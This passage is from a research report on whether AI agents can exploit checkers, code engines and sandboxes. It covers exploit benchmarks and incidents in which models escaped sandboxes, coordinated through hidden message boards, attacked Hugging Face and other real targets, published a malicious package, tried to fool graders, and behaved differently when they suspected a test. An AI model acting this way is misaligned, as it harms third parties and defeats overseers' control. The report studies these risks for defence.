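The proof-checker bugs were mostly ordinary mistakes, such as forgetting to apply a check to one kind of declaration. Chaliasos and colleagues found that similar mistakes caused most of the typing bugs in the Java, Scala, Kotlin and Groovy compilers. Those compilers are much larger than Lean's kernel, and their developers have had to balance soundness against speed, convenience and compatibility. A model that can find a missing case in a kernel built to be sound can probably find one in Scala's capture checking, which is newer and has received less scrutiny.

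One reason for caution is that a model attacking a proof checker can try thousands of ideas and check immediately whether any of them produced a proof of False. Rust's inconsistencies offer no such clear signal. But the bugs that matter most for containment are often just as obvious. For example, if a program of type `Int` deletes a file, you can tell something has gone wrong without consulting the language's specification.

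A more important difference is how the agent reaches the bug. Several of the Lean exploits depended on sending the kernel a declaration that the front end would never have produced. An agent in TACIT or ELBA can't do that, because it submits source code and the compiler processes it from the beginning. Those agents couldn't have exploited the Collatz bug. But Lean's front end could catch the faulty definition because Lean checks types twice, in two separate programs. If Scala's capture checker makes a mistake about a capability, there is no kernel to catch it.

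## Can AI models exploit bugs in the engines that run untrusted code?

A bug in the engine that runs a program can let the program escape, even if the type checker was right to accept it. Browsers and many web services run untrusted code on engines such as V8, which handles JavaScript and WebAssembly, or Wasmtime, which handles only WebAssembly. Researchers have tested AI models on engines like these far more thoroughly than on type checkers. In early 2026, the models could find bugs in the engines but rarely exploit them, and by autumn the best models were doing both.

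### A three-week search of Wasmtime

Wasmtime is supposed to keep each WebAssembly module within its own memory. On 9 April 2026, its developers published 12 security advisories, three times as many as in all of 2025. According to the Bytecode Alliance's *Wasmtime's April 9, 2026 Security Advisories* (2026), the developers found 11 of the flaws with AI tools in a three-week search, and a user found the other in ordinary use.

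Two of the flaws were critical because they could let a module reach memory outside its sandbox. Each of Wasmtime's two compilers, Cranelift and the newer Winch, had one of these flaws. Cranelift's flaw made it miscompile memory accesses on 64-bit Arm processors. Miscompilation can defeat a correct bounds check because the machine code may check one address and then use another. Most of the other nine flaws that the AI tools found could crash the host program or leak data.

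The developers' system used several AI agents to search the code for likely flaws and try to reproduce each one with a working demonstration, which filtered out false alarms. The developers aimed it mainly at the two compilers and the parts of the runtime that use unsafe Rust.

Wasmtime was already well defended. Its developers wrote it in Rust and constantly fuzzed it, which means testing it automatically with large numbers of generated inputs. Researchers had also formally verified the rules that Cranelift uses to choose machine instructions. Yet the critical Cranelift bug was in those rules. Version 32.0.0 had introduced it, and nobody had updated the mathematical model used for verification to match. When the developers updated the model, the verification flagged the same bug.

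Many of the flaws the AI tools found were in newer or less tested code. Four were in Winch, and three were in code that handles text strings, where no fuzzer had tried invalid input. The project also had no continuous fuzzing on Arm processors. Cranelift on Intel and AMD processors, which most production systems have used, had neither of the critical flaws.

Discoveries slowed after the first week and stopped after the second. Few bugs of these kinds may have remained, or the tools may have reached the limit of what they could find. Newer models helped people break Lean's kernel a few months after Claude Opus 4.6 had failed to, which is a reason to suspect that the tools had reached their limit.

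Wasmtime's developers guided the search and knew which parts of the code were most delicate. An agent running inside Wasmtime would not have their help, but it might be able to read the source code, which is public.

### Firefox: 22 bugs and two exploits

Finding a flaw in an engine is only part of an escape. Over two weeks in early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox as part of a project with Mozilla, the browser's developer. Anthropic also asked the model to exploit the vulnerabilities, as Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026) describe in *Reverse engineering Claude's CVE-2026-2796 exploit*. The model had a virtual machine, the bugs and a program that checked whether an exploit worked. In about 350 attempts, with varied hints about where to look, it exploited only two of the bugs.

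The target was also easier than a real browser. It was a stripped-down program that contained Firefox's JavaScript engine but lacked the process sandbox that normally confines it and some of the browser's other protections. To succeed, the model had to copy the contents of a secret file to another file, which JavaScript in that program should not be able to do. The researchers had to strengthen their checking program several times because the model kept finding ways to pass it without a real exploit.

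The exploit the researchers analysed relied on a type-checking failure. Firefox checks types where JavaScript and WebAssembly meet, but a shortcut for speeding up certain calls let through a function of the wrong type, so the engine could treat a number as a memory address. Rust's soundness bugs can corrupt memory in a similar way.

Ben Asher and colleagues repeated the test with five other Claude models, and none succeeded. They suspect this bug was unusually easy to exploit because the model did not have to combine several flaws or arrange the engine's memory in a complicated way. They also warned that Opus 4.6's result was a minimum and that later models would probably do better.

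Later tests supported this. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview 18 recent Firefox security patches, and the model used them to build eight exploits that ran code of its choice. It also built eight complete exploits from 21 patches to the Windows kernel, without access to the source code. Each gave an account with few privileges full control of the system. Opus 4.6 was tested on different Firefox bugs, so the two models' success rates are not directly comparable, but the difference is large.

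### How far do models get with a known V8 bug?

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) divides exploiting V8 into 16 steps, grouped in five tiers. This shows where failed attempts got stuck, which a count of finished exploits doesn't. Lee and Brumley tested nine models on 41 bugs that V8's developers had already fixed.

For each bug, the model received a short description, V8's source code, the patch that fixed the bug, and vulnerable and fixed versions of the engine, but no example that triggered the bug. It had 300 turns, each consisting of reasoning and one action, and the researchers ran every model three times on every bug. V8's heap sandbox, which is meant to confine memory corruption to one region, stayed on throughout.

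A program scored each attempt. For example, to test whether an exploit could read memory outside the heap sandbox, the program put a random number there and checked whether the exploit returned it. It repeated such tests three times with a different memory layout each time, so an exploit that relied on a memorised address would fail.

For four of the models, the table shows the number of bugs, out of 41, on which each model reached each tier in at least one of the three attempts. The last two rows are the two steps of the top tier.

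| What the model had to do | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run the code that the patch changed | 41 | 41 | 40 | 41 |
| Trigger the bug | 37 | 27 | 23 | 24 |
| Gain some control over memory inside the heap sandbox | 35 | 13 | 16 | 12 |
| Read or change memory outside it, or learn its layout | 21 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Redirect the engine to an address set by the test | 18 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
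| Run arbitrary code | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first row is weak evidence of ability, because the patch shows where the faulty code is. The models differed most in how often they escaped the heap sandbox. Seven of the eight public models never escaped it in these runs, and the eighth, GPT-5.5, did so on two bugs. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had not released to the public, escaped it on 21.

Lee and Brumley argue that reasoning, not the number of turns, limited the public models, since many got stuck with turns left. When Mythos Preview succeeded, it usually had some control inside the heap sandbox within about 40 turns, and it finished the exploit between turns 110 and 200. Its attempts cost $204 each on average.

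One of Mythos Preview's exploits surprised Lee, who has long experience attacking V8. He and another exploit developer had privately discussed the same approach to the bug and dismissed it as too complicated to work reliably. Mythos Preview made it work, with no public description of the technique to copy.

In Chrome, an attacker who could run arbitrary code in V8 would control roughly one browser tab, and the process sandbox would still separate them from the rest of the computer. A service that runs V8 in the same process as its secrets might not have that second barrier.

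### Why some reports say 18 bugs and others 21

Lee and Brumley repeated the whole test with coaching. The software occasionally sent the model messages, such as a reminder to submit its work or a request to keep going if it stopped early. Mythos Preview exploited 18 bugs to run arbitrary code without coaching and 16 with it. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) combines the two sets of runs and counts 21 different bugs. The Decoder also reported a leaderboard figure of 21 in May.

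The figure of 21 in the table counts the bugs on which Mythos Preview got beyond the heap sandbox without coaching, including three on which it never ran arbitrary code. Its match with the other figure of 21 is a coincidence.

The counts for GPT-5.5 differ too. In Lee and Brumley's paper, it exploited one bug to run arbitrary code, and only when it used Codex, OpenAI's own software for coding agents. That exploit cost $17.80. A week later, Cheng and colleagues gave the leaderboard count as two. Either way, public models rarely got as far as running arbitrary code in May 2026.

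With coaching, GPT-5.5 gained some control inside the heap sandbox on 22 bugs, up from 13, but Gemini 3.1 Pro's count fell from 16 to 8, partly because more of its runs ended in technical errors. A low score can therefore reflect a poor match between a model and the software around it.

Some agents also tried to get around the benchmark's restrictions. In an audit of 615 runs without coaching, Lee and Brumley recorded 19 cases in which an agent tried to inspect the scoring program or gain extra privileges, and two in which it tried to write outside its permitted folder. The restrictions blocked all 21 attempts.

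### How much do standard defences help?

ExploitBench kept V8's defences on. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of software with the defences off, then switched them on to measure the difference. The benchmark has 898 tasks based on real vulnerabilities, of which 520 are in ordinary programs and libraries, 185 in V8 and 193 in the Linux kernel.

The agent is given an input that triggers the bug and must turn it into an exploit. By default, it doesn't see the patch. To succeed, it must retrieve a secret that only unauthorised code could reach, and an AI judge must confirm that it used the intended bug. Each model had one attempt at each task, with a limit of two hours. The researchers had permission from OpenAI and Anthropic to switch off the filters that normally block such work.

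Mythos Preview produced working exploits for 157 tasks, GPT-5.5 for 120, and GPT-5.4 for 54. The other four models each produced 15 or fewer. The researchers then reran each model on the tasks it had solved, with standard defences turned on. For V8, these were the heap sandbox and address randomisation, which places code and data at unpredictable locations in memory.

| Target | Mythos Preview, defences off | Mythos Preview, defences on | GPT-5.5, defences off | GPT-5.5, defences on |
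|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary programs | 107 | 25 | 71 | 10 |
| V8 | 38 | 17 | 27 | 3 |
| Linux kernel | 12 | 3 | 22 | 8 |
| Total | 157 | 45 | 120 | 21 |

The defences stopped 71% of Mythos Preview's exploits and 82% of GPT-5.5's. They stopped all of the other models' V8 and kernel exploits except one kernel exploit by GPT-5.4. The defences hindered Mythos Preview, the strongest model, the least, and nearly half of its V8 exploits still worked. But two strong models are too few to establish that such defences work less well against stronger models.

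Mythos Preview succeeded on 17 of 185 V8 bugs in ExploitGym, a much lower rate than its 18 of 41 in ExploitBench. Differences between the tests could explain the gap. ExploitGym withheld the patch, set a time limit and allowed one attempt instead of three. It also included many bugs found by automatic testing, some of which may be impossible to exploit.

When the time limit was extended to six hours with defences off, Opus 4.6 made almost no progress after the first half hour, while Mythos Preview, the stronger model, was still solving new tasks well after the second hour. A score under a two-hour limit therefore understates what the stronger model could do with more time.

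Persistence also affected the weaker models' scores. Opus 4.7 often gave up early because it had decided that a bug was not exploitable, and it solved 7 tasks, while the older Opus 4.6 solved 15.

Agents also found bugs that nobody had pointed out to them. Mythos Preview retrieved the secret in 226 tasks and GPT-5.5 in 210, but in many cases they used a different bug from the intended one. Usually the agent had noticed a more useful flaw close by. Sometimes it decided that the given bug was a dead end and searched the program for another. Wang and colleagues left these cases out of the main score to compare models on the same bugs. The cases should count when judging containment, since an agent can also escape through an unexpected flaw.

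Under the standard prompt, OpenAI's default filters blocked GPT-5.5 before its first action in 88.2% of tasks, and the model made no progress towards an exploit in the rest. The tasks openly asked for an exploit, so the experiment did not test whether the filters would detect an agent that began building one during ordinary programming work.

### Results since August 2026

The first results for GPT-6 Astra came in September. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a score of 100% on ExploitBench. Under OpenAI's scoring, a model gets full marks for a bug only if it runs arbitrary code in at least one of five attempts, so Astra must have done this for all 41 bugs. Penligent, a security company that reproduced OpenAI's launch figures, lists 78.5% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

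OpenAI warns that Astra may have known some of the answers, since the bugs are public and people have written about them. In one case, Astra failed to exploit the bug it was given, then recalled and used a different V8 bug that affected the same version. The perfect score therefore doesn't mean that Astra exploited all 41 intended bugs.

To reduce this problem, OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious V8 bugs that became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. Astra scored 39.0% and Sol 11.5%, according to Penligent. Astra's drop from 100% is consistent with it having relied partly on memory in the original test, but the newer bugs may also be harder. The new score is better evidence of Astra's ability than the perfect one. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra also found and used two zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws unknown to the software's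 developers, so it could go beyond the bugs it was given.

Astra also outperformed Sol on an updated version of ExploitGym with 869 tasks, solving 42.4% to Sol's 30.3%. Mythos Preview solved 157 tasks, or 17.5%, in May, but the figures are not directly comparable because OpenAI limited how much text a model could produce instead of how long it could run. The new version keeps the test environment offline, which makes cheating and escapes harder.

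Sol was less than a third as successful as Astra at exploiting the newest bugs, but it was almost as good at finding bugs. On SEC-bench Pro, which tests whether models can find them in V8 and in Firefox's engine, Sol scored 79.1% and Astra 85.4%. Similarly, Anthropic reported in July that Claude Opus 5 had become better at identifying vulnerabilities but was still far behind Claude Mythos 5 at exploiting them. Models seem to have improved earlier and more evenly at finding bugs than at exploiting them.

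OpenAI also asked Astra to break into a widely used browser from scratch. Human experts supervised for safety but could not suggest ideas or steer the research. Astra had the browser's source code, ordinary research tools, web access and up to 64 subagents. After 29 hours, it had an exploit that escaped the browser's sandbox. The experts then noticed that this version of the browser lacked some of the usual protections, and Astra adapted the exploit to the official release in another 12 hours. In a separate test, it found several previously unknown flaws in an operating-system kernel and used one to gain full control from an ordinary account, all within 12 hours.

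Irregular, a security company that tested Astra for OpenAI, got more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of the company's 226 challenges in real software and hardware, compared with 34 for Sol, and some of its attacks used zero-days in browsers. But Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI's browser test shows that Astra can break at least one hardened target when it has plenty of time and computing power, but Irregular's results suggest that it can't do so routinely.

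Anthropic's models have also improved. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 substantially outperformed Opus 5 on ExploitBench, ExploitGym and a Firefox test. In October, Anthropic's *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (2026) described five attacks that an unreleased model had built by combining flaws in widely used software. One let an attacker run code in Chrome after a single click by the victim, another worked against Safari, and a third ran code on Linux machines without any click. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Anthropic released a model in November that was even better at finding vulnerabilities.

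### Attacks on the kind of engine that contains an agent

Most of these benchmarks give the model a known bug. ExploitBench supplies the patch, ExploitGym supplies an input that triggers the flaw, and in the Firefox study the model worked on vulnerabilities it had already found. An agent running in an up-to-date engine would have to discover a new flaw. But if the operator is slow to install updates, the agent may have much the same information as a model in ExploitBench, because patches for open-source engines are usually public.

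OpenAI's Sandbox Bench is closer to the situation of a contained agent. It has 22 challenges based on language runtimes, programs that read files, and proxies that control network access. OpenAI says these targets were inspired by those in its internal systems. The model gets the source code and has to find a flaw, exploit it and retrieve a secret. All but one of the flaws were zero-days.

| Target | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
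|---|---|---|
| Language runtimes | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Programs that read files | 5 of 14 | 0 of 14 |
| Network proxies | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

Five runtimes are too few to estimate a reliable success rate, and OpenAI has not named them because their developers are still fixing the flaws. The runtimes may be much weaker than V8 or Wasmtime. OpenAI says its security doesn't depend on them because it surrounds them with containers, operating systems and hardened virtual machines. Even so, this is the most direct public evidence that a current model can find and exploit new flaws in the kind of runtime a developer might use to contain an agent.

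However, Astra's targets were copies in a test environment, not the engine containing it at the time. The same is true of the V8 and Firefox tests, and none of the engine tests has an agent attack the engine running its own code. SandboxEscapeBench does test whether models can get out of a container, but that is an operating-system sandbox.

A real escape attempt could be harder in some respects than ExploitBench, where an agent can rebuild V8, examine it with debugging tools and submit as many attempts as its turns allow. Lee and Brumley did not test whether the exploits would still work if the agent was unsure which version of the engine it faced. A failed exploit often crashes the engine, so an agent that experimented on its own sandbox might alert the operator before it succeeded. But a coding agent that can download and compile open-source software may be able to build a copy of the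 engine and practise on that first.

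## Have agents left their sandboxes in tests and in use?

Many coding agents work inside a Linux container, often one made with the Docker software. In March 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, and the University of Oxford released SandboxEscapeBench, which tests whether a model can get out of its container. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) describes how the benchmark works and how well models have done on it.

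### SandboxEscapeBench

The model starts inside the container, usually with administrator rights there, and has instructions to escape. The researchers don't tell it which weakness they put in. To succeed, it must return a secret from a file on the machine that hosts the container. That host is a virtual machine with no known vulnerabilities, so a model that escapes the container is still inside a second sandbox.

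The benchmark has 18 scenarios in three layers. Four involve the software that manages groups of containers, eight involve the runtime that starts a container and applies its settings, and six involve the operating-system kernel. An expert rated each scenario from 1 to 5 by how long an experienced security professional would need. Those rated 1 or 2 would take less than half an hour. According to AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?*, the hardest would take one to two hours.

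In the first round, each model made five attempts at every scenario. The strongest models usually succeeded at levels 1 and 2. At level 3, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 each succeeded in 40% of attempts, and no model solved any scenario at level 4 or 5. Across all levels, GPT-5 succeeded in 50% of attempts and Opus 4.5 in 49%, compared with 18% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Many attempts cost about a dollar.

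GPT-5.2 is newer than GPT-5 but scored only 27%. Marchand and colleagues suggest a change in training may have weakened its skills as an agent. Like Opus 4.7 in ExploitGym, GPT-5.2 tended to give up early, and in 92% of its failures it stopped with budget left.

Within two months, a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, had succeeded at least once in every scenario in the benchmark, including the hardest. It had a budget of 100 million tokens (the short pieces of text that models process) per attempt, compared with 2.5 million for the first models, and in the earlier tests success had risen with the budget. But Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.5 also had the larger budget and failed about twice as often as Mythos Preview, so the budget doesn't fully explain its success.

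In all 14 of Mythos Preview's failed attempts, the sandbox stopped responding after the model tried a destructive exploit. The researchers count these as failures because a crash in real use would attract attention and leave the agent unable to act.

### Misconfigured, outdated and sound containers

Every container in the benchmark has a deliberate weakness. Some are misconfigured, for example with privileges they don't need or access to the service that controls Docker. Other scenarios use unpatched software with a published flaw. Even a perfect score therefore doesn't show that a model could escape from a correctly configured, up-to-date container. That would require an unpublished flaw, like the one GPT-6 Astra found in an operating-system kernel in OpenAI's tests.

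The easiest scenarios are still realistic. Marchand and colleagues note that these mistakes occur in developer tools and hastily built agent prototypes. During development, models also found four ways out that the researchers had not intended. Two used default login details left in the virtual machine, and another used an eBPF flaw in an operating-system kernel chosen for a different bug. Since these researchers specialize in sandbox escapes, ordinary developers probably leave more such openings.

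### Four commercial coding agents

An agent may not have to break its container to escape its sandbox. In July 2026, Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel of Pillar Security reported seven ways for coding agents to cross their boundaries in *The Week of Sandbox Escapes*. The products were Cursor, OpenAI's Codex, and Google's Gemini CLI and Antigravity.

Most of the seven had the same cause. A coding agent must be able to edit files in the project folder, and some of those files contain settings that tell other programs what to run. The user's code editor and its extensions read these files outside the sandbox, with the user's full permissions. If the agent changes the settings, one of these trusted programs may do something the sandbox would have blocked.

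Two of the findings resemble failures from earlier sections. Antigravity's macOS sandbox, like pysandbox, allowed everything except a list of forbidden operations, and the list was incomplete. Codex let a command run without approval because the command's name suggested that it only read data, although it could do more with certain arguments.

Cursor fixed the three flaws that affected it alone. OpenAI fixed the Codex command flaw and paid the researchers a bounty for a high-severity bug. Cohen and colleagues also list a fix for a flaw that let the agent reach Docker's control service in Cursor, Codex and Gemini CLI. Google accepted both Antigravity reports as valid but lowered their severity, because an attacker would first have to persuade the user to trust a malicious project. That reasoning is weaker for coding agents than for most software, since developers often open projects written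 by strangers. Google did not patch the Antigravity flaws, according to The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them*.

Human researchers found these routes and expected an attacker to trigger them by prompt injection, so the findings don't show that an agent would look for such a route without instructions. But they reveal a gap that better type checking would not close. Suppose TACIT gives an agent a capability for a project folder, and the agent writes a settings file there that the user's editor later applies. The program is well typed and the compiler correctly accepts it, but the harm comes from outside the interface. Moon and Varshney's assumption of effect exclusivity rules out this case.

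### An escape on request

In April 2026, Anthropic reported in Claude Mythos Preview's system card, which describes its tests of the model, that the model had escaped its sandbox after testers asked it to. Fortune (2026) reported that the sandbox had no internet connection. According to Tech Newsday, the card calls the exploit "moderately sophisticated", and the researcher in charge learned of the escape from an unexpected email. The model also went beyond its instructions by publishing details of what it had done, which, unlike the requested escape, is some evidence of its inclinations.

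### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

Several models went much further in 2026 without such an instruction. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) groups incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and AISI in which testers had asked the models only to complete a cybersecurity evaluation. For Meta, it cites a news report from August that a model had hacked another company during testing. The citation gives too little detail to tell whether Meta's model broke through a barrier or found one already open.

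OpenAI's incident was the largest. In July, the company was running the exploit benchmark ExploitGym on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an especially persistent research model that it did not plan to release. The agents were meant to work separately and without internet access, but they could all download software packages from a service that OpenAI hosted.

OpenAI reports that on 9 July, one agent broke out of its sandbox and gained full control of the virtual machine around it, and a second did the same independently. OpenAI's network controls blocked the second agent's first attempt to reach the internet. The agent then got past them by exploiting the package service, which had its own internet connection. OpenAI had tested this sandbox and considered it sound, but the agents combined several previously unknown flaws.

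The agents also used the package service to leave each other messages. The nonprofit evaluator METR investigated the incident with a researcher from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They exploited new flaws in the company's systems and used login credentials that people had accidentally exposed online. According to OpenAI, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

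The agents were trying to pass the test. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among these 198. Within hours, the agents worked out how to generate the secrets they were supposed to retrieve. But they had read in the ExploitGym paper that a judge also checks whether an agent used the intended bug, so they kept looking for a way to fool the judge. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the attack gained them nothing.

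Many agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task but joined anyway. Others declined, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. One agent hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead after another agent posted "GO" on the message board.

OpenAI had several warnings. In late May, an internal team saw agents using an earlier message board and reaching the internet against the rules. On 27 June, a monitoring tool detected agents scanning the research network, but the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. OpenAI linked its models to the attack only on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed it. OpenAI then locked away the research model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and delayed large training runs. It also began requiring automated monitoring of its strongest models' written reasoning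 when they use tools in training and tests.

OpenAI had described another escape the day before it disclosed the Hugging Face attack. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that OpenAI had paused a model that got out of a sandbox and posted to GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Fortune (2026) identified it as one of the models in the Hugging Face attack, but said it had not broken into another company's systems in the earlier cases.

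### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. It had found three incidents and later found a fourth. In each, the model had to retrieve a secret from a fictional company's computer, and the instructions said there was no internet access. But someone had misconfigured the test environment, leaving it connected to the internet. Unlike OpenAI's models, these had not needed an unknown flaw to get online, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026).

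Once online, the models attacked real targets. Anthropic considers Claude Mythos 5's case the most serious. The model published a malicious package on PyPI, the public site from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional company in its exercise. It identified the target as real but acted on the assumption that the exercise included it. An internal research model broke into third parties' accounts and stopped when it identified them as real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 attacked outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

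At first, Anthropic treated these incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models often wrote that they believed they were in a simulation. It changed its view after rerunning parts of the Mythos 5 incident with altered evidence. Stronger signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but didn't meaningfully change what it did until the evidence was unambiguous, when it stopped. Other copies of Mythos 5 that were shown the same computer output without the rest of the task were much more likely to conclude that the system was real.

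The internal research model's decision to stop also looks less reassuring after these experiments. In most reruns, it continued the attack.

Anthropic notified the affected organisations, gave METR access to its records and added tests for this kind of behaviour. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its next models raised the company's estimate of the catastrophic risk posed by misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing the incidents.

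### AISI's open internet connection

AISI's own incident took place between 25 and 28 July, while it was testing models on simulated computer networks. The task was again to find a protected piece of data. This time AISI had deliberately left internet access open so that agents could download tools, as was normal in its cybersecurity tests.

In 10 of 122 runs, agents acted against real people or organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a public software project and created fake identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused.

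AISI says this was not a sandbox escape, and it found no attempt to break out of the sandbox that protected its internal systems. The agents used a permitted connection for a purpose nobody had approved. In some runs, faulty instructions made the task seem impossible within its limits. These instructions can't fully explain the behavior, because agents behaved the same way in some runs where they had everything they needed.

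AISI stopped the tests within about an hour after its monitoring detected unusual traffic. It found no resulting real-world harm. It has since restricted internet access and added monitoring that can block actions during a test.

### How often do models cross a boundary unasked?

Developers also run controlled tests to measure how often agents leave their sandboxes, because incidents show only that it can happen. In one Anthropic test, the model works in a deliberately weakened sandbox, and testers record whether it uses credentials or files from outside. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 did so in 39% of scenarios, compared with 3.1% for Mythos 5.2, released in November, and 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5.

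In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Anthropic found a smaller improvement. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. A model could succeed in this test only by going beyond its permitted limits. The two sets of figures come from different tests and models, but they suggest that a low rate in one setting may not carry over to a harder one.

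Newer models don't always behave better. In AISI's simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unapproved attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5.

All these rates are harder to interpret if the model suspects a test. A model that expects to be watched may leave the outside files alone during a test but use them in ordinary work. A test can also overstate the risk, because a model may be more willing to attack victims it believes are imaginary. In Anthropic's simulation, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions only after stating that the environment was simulated. They were right, so the result can't show what they would do to a real target.

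According to Pogorelec, Mythos 5.2 writes that it suspects a test more often than other recent Claude models do, and Anthropic says this makes its behaviour outside tests harder to predict. Anthropic also looked at internal signs of such suspicion in a general audit of the model's behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites the audit's finding that awareness of a test appeared to influence a choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little indication of whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

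Test awareness alone probably doesn't explain the fall from 39% to 3.1%. Opus 5.5 showed less test awareness than Mythos 5.2 in the audit but did almost as well in the weakened sandbox. However, the audit used different scenarios, so this comparison is only suggestive. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic have disagreed about whether training or test awareness explains why newer models behaved better in replays of AISI's incident.

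A model's stated belief that it is in a simulation does not excuse what it does there. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed AISI's incident in simulation and found that Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for deciding that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that real people would be harmed. They found similar results in models from other companies. They recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model says that nothing is real.

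### Ability and inclination

The strongest evidence of ability comes from containers with known weaknesses, which the best models can reliably escape. Evidence about better sandboxes comes mainly from OpenAI's incident, in which two agents each took control of the virtual machine around their sandbox. But the wider attack depended on hundreds of agents sharing discoveries over several days, and METR concluded that together they reached milestones none could have reached alone. The incident is therefore weaker evidence of what a single coding agent could do in an afternoon.

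The evidence on whether agents tend to leave their sandboxes comes from unusual conditions. In the main incidents, testers had asked models to attack something and switched off safeguards that normally block such work, and many of the tasks were extremely hard or impossible. When OpenAI later reran ExploitGym with the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT uses, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell more than 100-fold in some cases. Anthropic also thinks this behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use.

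An agent may also attack its surroundings when its task doesn't involve hacking. On 8 May, during a training run at OpenAI, an agent working on a spreadsheet task couldn't download files it needed and tried to exploit the package service to reach the internet. The attempt failed, but other agents succeeded later that month. OpenAI found that such probing became more common during one of the research model's training runs, and that training had rewarded it, much as Meituan's training rewarded cheating in Lean.

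An agent confined by a type checker could face a similar obstacle if the types forbid something its task requires. None of the agents in these incidents is known to have attacked a type checker. They mostly used exposed credentials and flaws in services they could already reach.

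## Which defences make a checker or sandbox harder to break?

Developers usually fix a soundness bug or an escape once it is found, but this leaves undiscovered bugs in place. Other defences try to reduce the number of such bugs or make a single one less useful. *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* (2026) lists three for a proof checker's kernel: run an independent checker as well, prove the kernel correct, or keep it small enough for people to review. Developers can also put other kinds of barriers around the checker.

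### Independent checkers

If two teams write separate programs to enforce the same rules, a user can require both programs to accept a proof. How much this helps depends on how often the programs make the same mistake. Suppose checkers A and B each accept 1 bad input in 100. The probability that both accept a bad input is

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A),

where P(B | A) is the probability that B accepts a bad input that A has accepted. If their errors are independent, P(B | A) is still 1 in 100, and the pair misses 1 bad input in 10,000. If B repeats half of A's mistakes, the pair misses 1 in 200, which is only twice as good as one checker.

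Lean is a good test of this because outside developers have written several alternatives to its official kernel, including nanoda and lean4lean. The table lists eight soundness bugs that Lean's developers fixed in July and August 2026. The second column shows whether comparator stopped the bug when it used only the official kernel to recheck the proof outside the author's process. A dash means there is no published result.

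| Bug (date of fix) | Did a recheck in a separate process stop it? | nanoda | lean4lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefined variables in opaque declarations (22 July) | Yes | – | – |
| Unchecked arguments in nested types, used against Collatz (28 July) | No | Lacked this bug, but an older version accepted the Collatz proof through another | Had the same bug |
| Flaw in Lean's module system (10 August) | Yes | – | – |
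| Some propositions treated as ordinary data (10 August) | No | Rejected the bad proof | Rejected it in a later test |
| Clash with names the kernel uses internally (10 August) | Yes | – | – |
| Equality results that depended on earlier tests (21 August) | – | Rejected both exploits | – |
| Faulty check for propositions (21 August) | – | Accepted the bad proof | Probably lacked the bug |
| Overflowing counter in the runtime (21 August) | – | Unaffected | – |

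Nanoda's results are known for five of these bugs, and it stopped three. If those five were typical, P(B | A) would be 2 in 5, and the pair of checkers in the example would miss 1 bad input in 250. Five bugs are too few for a reliable estimate, but the record does not support the figure of 1 in 10,000.

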